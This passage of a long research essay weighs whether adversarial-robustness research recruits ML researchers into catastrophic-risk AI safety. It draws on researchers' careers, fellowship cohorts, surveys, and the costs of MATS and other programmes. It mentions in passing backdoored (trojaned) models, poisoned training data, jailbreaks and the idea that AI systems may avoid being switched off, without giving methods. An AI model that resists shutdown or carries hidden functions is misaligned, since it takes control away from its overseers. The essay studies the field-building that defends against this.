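Mądry, whose team made adversarial training the standard defence, began working on ML only after he joined MIT in 2015. In 2020 he told MIT News that he wanted "society to truly embrace machine learning", and that this required models people could use safely and understand. Someone could hold that aim without having thought about extinction. By December 2023 he was Head of Preparedness at OpenAI, and he told a US Senate forum that he would discuss safety "with a specific focus on catastrophic risk" (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, 2023).

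The bridge-problem argument predicts this order of events, but the cause is harder to establish. Open Philanthropy, a funder that worried about catastrophe, gave MIT $1.43 million over three years for Mądry's research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". He was in the Preparedness post a year after ChatGPT came out. His contact with the funder or the release of ChatGPT could have influenced him as much as the research did. He also didn't stay in the post for long, as OpenAI moved him in July 2024 to research on reasoning, which is closer to capabilities work.

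Mądry used the word "catastrophic" loosely. In a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, he said his idea of safety covered "anything that is merely catastrophic, whatever catastrophic means for you". Some safety work under that definition would address harms smaller than civilisation-scale ones.

Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon. When he joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, he told the university that he looked forward to sharing his "expertise on AI safety and robustness". He now chairs a four-person panel that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), he said the panel was "not just talking about existential concerns" but about the whole range of safety and security problems, including chatbots that damage people's mental health.

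Kolter does some work on catastrophic risk, if overseeing releases counts. His experience with robustness helped qualify him for that role, which is a benefit even if the experience never changed his mind. But taking an oversight post does not show what he believed when he began working on robustness, and oversight is not the technical research that recruiters hoped ML researchers would take up.

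Aditi Raghunathan is harder still to classify. As a second-year doctoral student at Stanford in 2018, she wanted to make ML systems provably reliable, "especially in the presence of adversaries". That year she won a fellowship that Open Philanthropy awarded partly for interest in the long-term effects of AI. She may have acquired that interest through her work on robustness or had it from the start.

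### Carlini's partial change of direction

Carlini has given the fullest account of such a change. In *Are large language models worth it?*, the published version of a keynote to language-model researchers, Carlini (2025) said that two or three years earlier he had spent almost all his time on problems such as adversarial examples, poisoned training data and stolen models. He was now spending about half his time on risks he would once have called science fiction. He was measuring how well language models could automate cyber-attacks, and looking for ways to prevent jailbreaks that might help someone make a biological weapon.

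He therefore at least partly meets the first three conditions. On the fourth, he attributed the new risks to recent advances in language models. He had published on adversarial examples for years before 2022 without taking such risks seriously. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Willison describes him as previously "deeply skeptical" that language models were useful at all. By 2025 Carlini would not have been surprised if, within five years, they could do most economically useful mental work better than human experts, or if they had improved only in ordinary, gradual ways.

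His work on the bridge problem seems to have determined what he could contribute once he was worried. Preventing jailbreaks draws on his experience attacking models. He told his audience that people are not interchangeable and that he would not write about AI's effect on jobs because he had no training in economics.

Carlini has also taken up only one kind of catastrophic risk, the deliberate misuse of AI by people. The bridge-problem argument was mostly about loss of control, which Carlini said he did not know how to research effectively. He disagreed with most of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, but he urged researchers to answer its arguments instead of dismissing them as science fiction.

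His move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in March 2025 adds only weak evidence that he took up catastrophic risk. Carlini (2025) explained in *Career Update* that he was leaving because DeepMind's leadership had made it difficult to publish security research. He chose Anthropic over starting a nonprofit or applying for a university post mainly because he could influence large models before their release. He planned to continue his work on adversarial ML, and he did not expect artificial general intelligence within two or three years.

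Carlini's attempt at recruitment shows how reluctant people can be to leave a tractable problem. After he gave a keynote at CRYPTO, a cryptography conference, a cryptographer asked why Carlini was trying to convince him to work on AI safety. The man said that cryptographers had not created the problem and that he wanted to work on "my nicely scoped math proofs". Carlini admitted that he had no great counterargument.

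### A complete group of fellows

Looking only at well-known people tends to turn up successes, so a fairer method is to take everyone in a group and see what each person did. The Open Phil AI Fellowship, which supported doctoral students in ML, is a convenient group because Open Philanthropy published the names. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) describes the research interests of the first seven fellows.

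| Fellow | Main interest when selected | Close to a bridge problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | Provably reliable and fair systems that withstand adversaries | Yes |
| Felix Berkenkamp | Robots that learn safely in uncertain surroundings | Yes |
| Ruth Fong | Explaining what neural networks represent internally | Yes |
| Jon Gauthier | How people learn language, and better objectives for language systems | Partly |
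| Chris Maddison | General tools for inference and optimisation | No |
| Michael Janner | Flexible problem-solving | No |
| Noam Brown | Strategic reasoning, including a program that beat top poker players | No |

Open Philanthropy chose these seven from more than 180 applicants. It looked for academic ability and careful reasoning, but also for interest in making AI's "long-term, large-scale impacts" a central focus of their research. Because the fellows had already expressed some interest in those impacts, the group is unsuitable for testing whether researchers who came for the problems later took up catastrophic risk. A fellow who now works on it may have intended to all along. Their later careers would be better evidence of how long such an interest lasts.

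The interest was compatible with capabilities work. Brown later joined OpenAI to work on models that reason. Aidan Gomez was one of the eight fellows in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019). He was already studying how to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, and he later co-founded Cohere, which builds language models. Neither man had worked on a bridge problem when he was selected, so their careers don't count against the premise that researchers move from bridge problems to catastrophic risk.

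Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* (2021) lists five fellows. By then the fellows' interests had changed, and none of the five gave robustness as a main interest. Collin Burns and Jesse Mu both wanted to use language to interpret ML models, and Tan Zhi-Xuan was studying how a machine could infer people's goals.

Of the twenty fellows in these three classes, only four described their aim as reliable or robust systems, and only Raghunathan mentioned adversaries. Ten more people received fellowships in 2020. Even with a complete record of what the four did next, they would be too few to estimate precisely how often such researchers take up catastrophic risk. If exactly one of them had done so, the rate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 81%.

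A better group to study would be the researchers who invented the ICLR 2018 defences that Carlini and his collaborators tested. The conference accepted their papers regardless of what they thought about the future of AI, and the group includes people who never became famous.

### What ML researchers have told surveys

Surveys cover many more people, but they measure opinions, not careers. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, which asked researchers how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compared the answers from three years.

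| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance | – | 48% | 38% |

An extremely bad outcome meant something like human extinction, on the assumption that machines eventually outperform people at every task.

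Support for safety research rose 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022. Only 167 people answered the question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 9 points between samples of that size. The 2-point rise in 2023 could easily be due to chance.

Worry about extinction did not rise along with support for safety research. The median estimate stayed at 5% throughout, and the share of pessimists fell between 2022 and 2023. The survey defined safety research as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks, so researchers could want more of it without fearing a catastrophe. More than half of those asked in 2023 also thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

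Other surveys found different levels of concern, partly because their questions differed. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 researchers from the main ML conferences, in which the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

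None of these surveys followed the same people over time, so some of the change since 2016 may have come from newcomers who already supported safety research rather than from established researchers who changed their minds.

### Familiarity with alignment

If bridge problems had led many people to alignment, ordinary ML researchers should by now know its main ideas. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS. He received 111 replies. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth worked on safety.

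Field asked respondents how well they knew several terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Another was coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. For comparison, he also asked about some technical ideas from ML.

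| Concept | Academics who had at most heard of it | All respondents who had at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 80% | 77% |
| Instrumental convergence | 70% | 63% |
| Scalable oversight | 63% | 58% |
| Markov random fields (ML) | 44% | 41% |
| The alignment problem | 30% | 33% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (ML) | 26% | 43% |

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and colleagues had written for ML researchers nine years earlier, included scalable oversight among its five problems. Most academics in the sample still knew little or nothing about scalable oversight. But many had also barely heard of some standard ML concepts, so specialisation explains part of this unfamiliarity. Robustness researchers may have known more, but Field did not separate them from the rest of the sample.

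Field's respondents were far more likely to accept the general concern about catastrophic risks than its details. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about these risks, 43% thought they were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

People who knew more about alignment tended to worry more. Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight fairly well agreed that "we can always just turn off" badly behaved systems, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggested that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity, but it is equally plausible that worry leads people to read about alignment. The relationship was also weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence accounted for about 5% of the variation in the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). The few safety researchers in the sample, most of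 whom came from a single fellowship, may account for some of this relationship.

About one in ten people replied, so the survey probably also overrepresents people interested in the subject. If so, familiarity in the wider field is even lower.

More recent studies report considerable concern among experts, but none sampled ordinary ML researchers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, though academics were more sceptical than company staff about explosive growth. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. An outcome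 could count as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so someone could expect a catastrophic loss without worrying about the survival of civilisation.

Changes in opinion have also had little visible effect on what people study. Carlini looked briefly through the papers at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling, where he was speaking. About 80% were on making models better, and 10% to 20% concerned safety, depending on how generously he counted. The proportions were about the same the year before.

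### Language models and other explanations

The strongest rival explanation for the interest in catastrophic risk is that AI became much more capable. Krueger and Krakovna both gave it on the *Current Issues in AI Safety* panel. Krueger said ChatGPT finally stopped people from dismissing the danger as a crazy idea that no serious researcher believed. Krakovna said many more ML researchers had taken safety seriously since language models arrived, though she still often met people who thought of AI systems as mere tools. Both had spent years trying to interest the field by other means, so they had no obvious motive to credit advances in AI instead.

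The most prominent changes of mind also fit this explanation. Yoshua Bengio once blamed the alarm about AI on science fiction, but he and Geoffrey Hinton now warn that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Both made their names by developing deep learning, and neither needed adversarial examples to bring him into the field.

The survey dates complicate this account. Grace and colleagues ran their 2022 and 2023 surveys fourteen months apart, so they must have finished the first before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Nearly all the rise in support for safety research had happened by then, so ChatGPT cannot have caused it. Earlier progress could have, since AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016 and GPT-3 surprised researchers in 2020. But the workshops and research agendas on robustness date from the same years, and the surveys cannot separate their influence from that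 of the technology.

Argument alone may have persuaded some people. Field tested whether it could by giving each respondent one of four short readings at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Respondents rated Russell's most favourably. Afterwards they were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and only 87 people got far enough to answer the later questions. Reading for five minutes is also very different from talking with a relative or friend who works on the subject, which is how Hadfield and Trager came to it.

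Another explanation is that AI companies now employ people to study catastrophic risks, and someone with experience attacking models is an obvious candidate. Such a person might take the job for its salary or technical interest without becoming more worried about the risks. The recruiting version of the bridge-problem argument could still count this as a success if the person did the work well.

### A comparison that could settle the question

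A count of robustness researchers who now work on catastrophic risk would not be enough, because some would have moved anyway. The number that matters is

extra recruits = *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀),

where *N* is the number of people who worked on the bridge problem, *p*₁ is the share who later took up catastrophic risk, and *p*₀ is the share who would have done so without it. If 1% of 2,000 researchers moved but 0.5% would have moved anyway, the bridge problem produced ten extra recruits, not twenty.

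Nobody can observe *p*₀ directly, but a researcher could estimate it from a comparison group. The researcher would pair each person who published a first conference paper on adversarial robustness in 2017 with someone who published a first paper on ordinary image classification that year, at a similar university and with a similar record. The researcher would exclude anyone who had already shown concern about catastrophic risk, for example in a forum post or a fellowship application. Assessors would then judge whether each person's later papers dealt with catastrophic risk, without knowing which group the person belonged to.

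If everyone started in the same year, they would all have been at the same career stage when ChatGPT appeared. If robustness research changed people's concerns by itself, robustness researchers should have moved more often than the other group before the end of 2022. If language models were the only cause, both groups should have moved at similar rates after that date. Carlini's career suggests a third pattern, in which few people in either group move before 2022 but robustness researchers move more often afterwards, because they have skills that the new work requires.

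The study would have to be large if few researchers take up catastrophic risk. It would need about 2,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 1%, but only about 280 per group for a difference between 5% and 1%. A single year might not supply enough people for the larger study, though Carlini's list of nearly 14,000 papers on adversarial examples would be a good place to look for authors from other years.

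Matching cannot remove every difference between the groups. A student who chooses to study how systems fail may already be more inclined to worry about AI than one who chooses to make systems more accurate. The best evidence would come from students who did not choose their topic. Many doctoral students work on whatever their adviser has a grant for, so a researcher could compare the students of professors who narrowly won a grant for robustness research with those of professors who narrowly missed one.

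## Did courses and fellowships supply trained people at a reasonable cost?

Waiting for machine learning researchers to move into AI safety is slow, so people who wanted more safety researchers also tried to train them. A course or fellowship has a budget and a list of participants, so one could in principle calculate the cost of each researcher it produced. But most published figures cover only how many people finished and what they thought of the programme.

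### ML Safety Scholars

In the summer of 2022 the Center for AI Safety ran ML Safety Scholars, a ten-week online programme in which students, mostly undergraduates, learned ML and deep learning before taking Hendrycks's safety course. Woodside reported in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that more than 450 people applied and the center admitted just over 100, of whom 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. The application form had asked whether students had 30 to 40 hours a week free, and many had assumed this was an exaggeration. Deep learning proved so hard that students spent only about two weeks on safety instead of the planned three.

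Of the 63 graduates, 44 said that the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said the opposite. All 63 graduates answered, because the center paid the last of their stipend only after they completed the survey. The survey did not include students who dropped out.

Woodside, who managed the programme, advertised it on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong and through effective altruism groups. The center admitted few students with no background in the movement, so most of them had probably encountered the argument about catastrophe before they learned to train a neural network. A bridge problem is supposed to attract people who already know machine learning and have yet to take an interest in that argument, so the programme provides little evidence about how to interest an indifferent ML researcher.

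The center later put the budget at $330,000, or about $5,200 per graduate. That is cheap for a summer of teaching, but the graduates were still years from doing research. Woodside wrote that the "real test" would be a survey the following spring of what the graduates had gone on to do. The center does not appear to have published such a survey, and it has since replaced the programme with a shorter course.

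### MATS

MATS, the main research training programme for newcomers, also recruits people by appealing to AI risk. Its name originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and it describes its purpose as reducing "frontier AI risk". Fellows spend about three months on a project under a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic or the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. On a mailing list for computational linguists, who might have been good targets for a bridge problem, MATS instead offered to help people start a career in AI safety.

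Many people want to join these programmes. Transformer reported that applications to MATS had risen roughly twentyfold in three years, although other figures suggest slower growth. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, gives 461 applicants for summer 2023, and MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 2,210 for summer 2026. That is less than a fivefold rise, or about 69% a year. MATS's co-director gave almost the same rate, 70%, in a forum post (Kidd (2025), in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*). Transformer may have counted from an earlier cohort. Summer 2025 had 1,454 applications, so a twentyfold rise to that number would have started from about 73, which is possible for a programme in its first year.

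MATS's *Summer 2026* describes that cohort as the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. About one applicant in 18 got a place, so direct recruitment can attract far more people than the field's main fellowship can take, which nobody could have said in 2015. But most applicants are not established ML researchers. The share of applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in the winter cohort before last summer's, then fell to 8% last summer, though the breakdown omits a quarter of last summer's applicants.

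MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in alignment, transparency or security. Such figures can depend heavily on who replies. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports an earlier survey in which 46% of alumni from the first four cohorts (72 people) responded, and 78% of respondents were working on alignment. The share among all alumni of those cohorts could therefore have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

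In a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, which MATS warns is biased towards the successful, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from helping employers recognise people who were already able. Mentors have trouble recognising able people in advance. MATS (2026) found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A standard coding test predicted who would get in but not how well they would do.

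For winter 2027, each fellow gets a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing. If 75% stay in the field, that is $57,600 per person who stays, not counting housing, staff and mentors' time. If half of those who stay would have found safety jobs anyway (a share invented here for illustration), the cost per additional person doubles to $115,200. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate.

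### The Center for AI Safety's cost models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety commissioned models that tried to estimate how much additional research a programme causes. They measured it in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for the ML field who is studying something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. For each participant,

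QARYs = *s* × *a* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *k*(*t*) d*t*

The variable *s* is the weight of the participant's job relative to a research scientist's. A professor counts as 10, and an engineer or a doctoral student as 0.1. The variable *a* is the participant's ability. The terms inside the integral are the time spent on research in year *t*, the relevance of the topic, productivity, a discount for later work, and the chance that the person is still in AI. The modellers then subtracted what the same people would have produced without the programme.

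They gave a simple example of ten undergraduates on a programme costing $200,000. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, starts in two years and works until year 60, always on adversarial robustness and with no discounting. That gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs each, or 58 per $1 million. The full models produced these results:

| Programme | Whom it reached | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
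|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | School students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars | Mostly undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Safety group at a top university | Undergraduates and doctoral students | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends | Undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | ML researchers and engineers | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS safety workshop | ML researchers | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
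| NeurIPS safety social | ML researchers | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| For comparison: one year of a talented scientist's work on trojans | – | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition to find hidden functions in models, is the clearest case of recruiting through a problem. The workshop mixed the two approaches by offering extra prizes for discussing existential risk. Both the competition and the workshop did much better than ML Safety Scholars, which seems to support the bridge-problem argument.

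But the advantage depends on assuming very small changes in the behaviour of many people. The modellers assumed that entering the Trojan Detection Challenge would shift 2% of a researcher's later work towards trojans. For the social, they counted roughly everyone who stayed more than five minutes, about 300 people. The 150 QARYs therefore amount to half a year of extra research per attendee. A reader who checked the code found this surprising, and it is hard to believe.

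The modellers acknowledged that these inputs were weak. Most came from the center's staff and from people who ran such programmes, often after only a moment's thought, and several of the programmes were the center's own. The modellers recommended that future studies compare participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group. Until someone does that, the results are more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for ranking programmes.

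One of those assumptions is that research is worth 20% less for each year it is delayed, because an early arrival in a small, fast-growing field can influence everyone who comes later. At that rate, six years of research in eight years' time, roughly when a third-year undergraduate might finish a doctorate, would be worth one year today. Together with allowances for productivity and for people leaving AI, this discount cut the estimate for ML Safety Scholars from about 1,000 QARYs per $1 million to 19. The estimates for programmes for working researchers fell much less. Someone who expects safety research to become more useful once advanced systems exist would use a low or negative discount rate, and at a low enough rate the undergraduate stipends had the highest estimate.

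The choice of problem matters at least as much. The center's staff gave adversarial robustness a relevance of 1, trojans 10 and power-averseness 100. By these weights, a career spent on adversarial examples would contribute 1% as much as one spent on power-averseness. A hypothetical prize for work on power-averseness, otherwise much like the trojan competition but with less prize money, would produce an estimated 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, about 25 times as many as the trojan competition.

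### How many people work on safety, and who is scarce

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21% a year to the technical figures, which would imply about 730 technical people by autumn 2026.

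McAleese used his judgement to estimate these numbers from organisations' staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. They are probably too low. He estimated that 30 people worked on safety at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought its safety team had more than 40. Another pointed out that he had revised his figures for past years upwards, and suggested that he might be missing a third to a half of the field. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a change in his method. Even twice his estimate would fall short of the thousands that Hendrycks wanted, although the estimate excludes many academics who work on robustness outside safety organisations.

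Applications to MATS have been growing more than three times as fast as McAleese's count of technical jobs. Applications to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, were growing 4.7-fold a year, according to Kidd. So the field has many more beginners who want to join than places for them. Garg spent months applying for short research jobs in safety, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far", before comparing the projects at four fellowships in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*.

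Employers are short of people who need little supervision. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said they had too few senior researchers to train the juniors they could afford to hire. They said the most essential quality, and the hardest to teach, was "research taste", the ability to pick a promising question and drop a bad one without being told. They also wanted people who could find their way around a large company's code, and, for policy jobs, people who had worked in government.

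METR, a nonprofit that tests what new AI models can do, has also struggled to hire. It was offering salaries of up to $503,000 and had only 35 staff, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money to grow many times larger but could not find the people. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reported a similar shortage of people qualified to audit AI companies and warned that training them could take longer than many expect.

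Because of this shortage, a fellowship's budget understates the resources it uses, since its mentors are people other organisations are also trying to hire. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* argues that some staff at safety organisations might do more good by bringing in others than through their own research. This is more likely to be true of staff who can train future mentors than of those who add to the number of beginners waiting for one.

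The case for bridge problems is also stronger because an ML researcher who has run a laboratory for ten years could supervise others almost immediately after moving to alignment, while most people who come through a summer fellowship cannot. But such researchers may not be good at choosing alignment problems, particularly if they spent those years on defences that did not work.

### A break-even example

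All the numbers in this example are invented. A bridge programme reaches 1,000 ML researchers, and 3% of them become dedicated safety researchers, which gives 30. Direct recruitment at the same cost reaches 60 people, and 40% of them do so, which gives 24. The bridge programme is the better option, but only if the other 970 people it reached make no difference.

If each of the 970 does work worth 1% of a dedicated researcher's, as the center's relevance weights would imply for adversarial robustness, they add 9.7 and the bridge total rises to 39.7. If each instead does 1% as much harm, through capabilities externalities, the total falls to 20.3 and direct recruitment wins. In general, if *N* people take part, a share *c* cross over and each of the rest is worth *v*,

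bridge total = *N* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *v*]

If 3% of 1,000 people cross over, the two programmes are equally valuable when *v* is about −0.6%. Nobody can measure the side effects of an average robustness paper that precisely. The result is also sensitive to the crossover rate, which no study has measured. If the remaining researchers have no effect, the bridge programme is more valuable only if more than 2.4% cross over.

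Delay can also reverse the ranking. Suppose direct recruits start at once, crossing over takes five years, and each year of delay reduces a person's value by 20%, as in the center's models. The 30 people who cross over are then worth about as much as 9.8 people who start at once (30 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 9.8).

| | Others add 1% each | Others add nothing | Others subtract 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge programme, no delay | 39.7 | 30 | 20.3 |
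| Bridge programme, five-year delay | 19.5 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| Direct recruitment | 24 | 24 | 24 |

With the delay, direct recruitment has the higher total in every column. If five more years of experience made each person who crosses over worth two newcomers, the bridge programme's delayed totals would rise to about 29, 20 and 10, and would exceed those of direct recruitment only where the others do useful work.

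### Short timelines and automated research

A steady discount may be the wrong way to account for delay if human research will matter only until AI systems can do it better. Suppose this happens in *T* years and every researcher contributes equally each year until then. Direct recruits provide 24 × *T* years of work, and people who cross over provide 30 × (*T* − 5). The two are equal when *T* is 25. If the other 970 each contribute 1% of a researcher's work from the start, the break-even point falls to about nine and a half years. A funder who expects AI to be doing most safety research within five years should therefore give the recruiting version of the bridge-problem argument no weight for new programmes, although a bridge problem might still be worth solving for its own sake.

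People at MATS wrote in *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* that the programme has tried since summer 2022 to get as many people working in parallel as it prudently can. They would prefer slower, more careful growth if there were more time, because rapid growth carries its own risks.

AI systems already do a growing share of research, which affects which recruits are worth having. Some people MATS interviewed at leading AI companies said the way they worked had completely changed in three years, with AI agents now building whole features. Senior engineers got more out of the agents because they noticed badly designed code that juniors often accepted. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to run experiments and more people who could choose the questions and check the results.

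A student who starts on adversarial examples in 2026 and moves to AI safety in 2031 would arrive at the end of that period. The student's old problem would also be easy to hand to AI agents, because it has an agreed score that is easy to compute, which is also what made it attractive to doctoral students.

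## Does recruiting this way pull the field off course?

Bridge problems bring in many people who never take up catastrophic risk. These people write and review papers and supervise students, so if enough of them arrive, they can change what the field studies. Some critics think this has already done harm. Others think the newcomers were doing AI safety all along and didn't need to move on to catastrophic risk.

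### Drift

A field drifts when it gradually moves from its founding question to whatever is easiest to publish or fund, as nanotechnology did when it dropped Eric Drexler's question. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky (2022) argued that AI safety was in a similar state. He thought almost everyone in the field had chosen problems "on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper claiming success". In his view, the most important problems were out of reach, and someone who could already publish and get funding had little reason to attempt one and fail. He also thought the field could not recognise real progress, so another billion dollars would produce mostly noise.

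Yudkowsky doubted that recruits from other fields would help much, however brilliant they were. Quick, clear feedback makes it easy to see who is good at something, but those people may do worse where nobody can tell a good result from a bad one. Amodei had given quick feedback as his main reason for studying present systems, but Yudkowsky distrusted the people such feedback attracts. He conceded that very talented people had a better chance than most, especially if they were in their twenties, were interested, and had done the reading.

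A month later, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares described what he thought newcomers were neglecting. He expected a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its intended goals do not. He compared this to human evolution, in which natural selection shaped people to have children, but people became clever enough to invent birth control. He thought nobody knew how to make a system that, after such a change, would still pursue even a goal as simple as turning as much matter as possible into diamond, which is much easier to define than honesty.

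He thought most new researchers either had plans that didn't address this problem or studied some feature of current systems and called it alignment, which weakened the word's meaning. He compared the field to pandemic experts who ignore the worst outbreaks and encourage people to eat healthily.

His post includes a dispute about image classifiers. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman were trying to make classifiers detect when their training was ambiguous. In their test, the expression on every training face matched the text on the picture, so the training did not determine which of the two the classifier was supposed to label. Given a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, the classifier was meant to refer the choice to a person. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger replied that a cautious image classifier and a safe general intelligence had as little in common as a safe bridge and a safe elevator.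 He also feared that success with classifiers would give the field a false sense of progress.

Gorman agreed that the larger problem was not just a scaled-up version of the smaller one, but said that researchers had to reduce it to something they could start studying. Armstrong said that after many years he had concluded that philosophy and mathematics had reached their limits, perhaps temporarily, and that the field needed experiments. He was already committed to alignment, so a newcomer's indifference doesn't explain his choice of a tractable problem. Soares thought the method was worth having but did not see how it addressed the sharp left turn.

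Even if Soares was right about the hard problem, drift may not reduce the number of people working on it. Suppose a field has 100 people, 20 of them on the hard problem, and recruiters bring in 900 more, of whom 20 take it up. The share working on it falls from 20% to 4%, but the number doubles. Soares wrote that he would start to feel hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated plans that addressed the problem, even if he doubted each plan. The other 880 newcomers do harm only if they take money, mentors or attention from the 40. Yudkowsky assumed that they would, but gave no measurements. The shortage of senior researchers makes it plausible that they would take mentors.

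Hendrycks and Woodside thought drift was most likely when a problem's link to existential risk was indirect. They warned that even researchers motivated by that risk might come to care about a substitute goal, and they wanted researchers and funders with that motivation to watch for drift.

They complained that the safety community had spent too much effort on reinforcement learning, which its leaders favoured as the more general framework, while most of ML concentrated on other kinds of deep learning. People who cared about the risk had made that mistake, so keeping such people in charge does not ensure that they choose the right problems, though it does protect the field's purpose.

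### Critch's career advice

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, worried that people who already took the risk seriously were being advised to go into general AI research so that they would be around to help make it safe. In *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, which had appeared by May 2018, he warned that these people would feel pressure to pretend their work was relevant to safety. He also warned that companies would fill up with people who seemed to care, creating a false sense of security. "Just standing nearby doesn't actually help", he wrote, unless the person is doing technical safety research.

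He had seen the same thing among environmentalists who said they were working on climate change by studying the roots of an obscure tree, but could not explain how their results would help. He contrasted them with scientists who had estimated their chances of finding a bacterium that could safely remove carbon from the atmosphere.

Critch still encouraged students to enter good graduate programmes in AI. He told them to choose early projects that would help them understand safety, not to claim that the results would be useful to anyone else, and to start contributing once they were ready. By this standard, adversarial examples could be a good first project for a student who admits that the work is practice.

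The student still has to move on. In a podcast interview that Bensinger (2019) posted as *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*, the host, Robert Wiblin, said people tend to get stuck in their current work and convince themselves it is very useful. His guest, Paul Christiano, agreed.

### Capabilities externalities

Wiblin and Christiano were discussing the views of Pushmeet Kohli, who worked on robustness at DeepMind and saw no sharp line between safety research and other AI research, since making a system more reliable also makes it more capable. If he was right, work on a bridge problem can easily make AI more capable as a side effect. One of Critch's readers gave the example of systems that learn from less data. They could learn people's values sooner, before a developer in a hurry cut corners, but they would also learn everything else faster.

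Christiano accepted that safety and capability were closely linked, but distinguished work that changes the course of AI development from work that only changes its speed. Suppose that ordinary progress makes models 10 points more capable and 2 points safer each year. A method that adds 10 points of capability and 2 of safety only makes next year's models arrive early, while one that adds 2 points of safety and no capability makes models safer than they would otherwise have been at the same level of capability.

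On this view, the average piece of AI research does nothing for safety, almost by definition, because it speeds everything up equally. Christiano therefore thought people who cared about the long term should be "fussy" and favour problems that companies do not have to solve to make useful products. It is harder to recruit researchers to work on such problems.

Adversarial training does fairly well by his standard. Christiano was enthusiastic about it because ordinary training gives a system no feedback on a disastrous failure that has never come up. An adversary can supply examples, though only of failures it can find. The method probably also does little to advance general capabilities, as Hendrycks and Woodside argued.

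### Safetywashing

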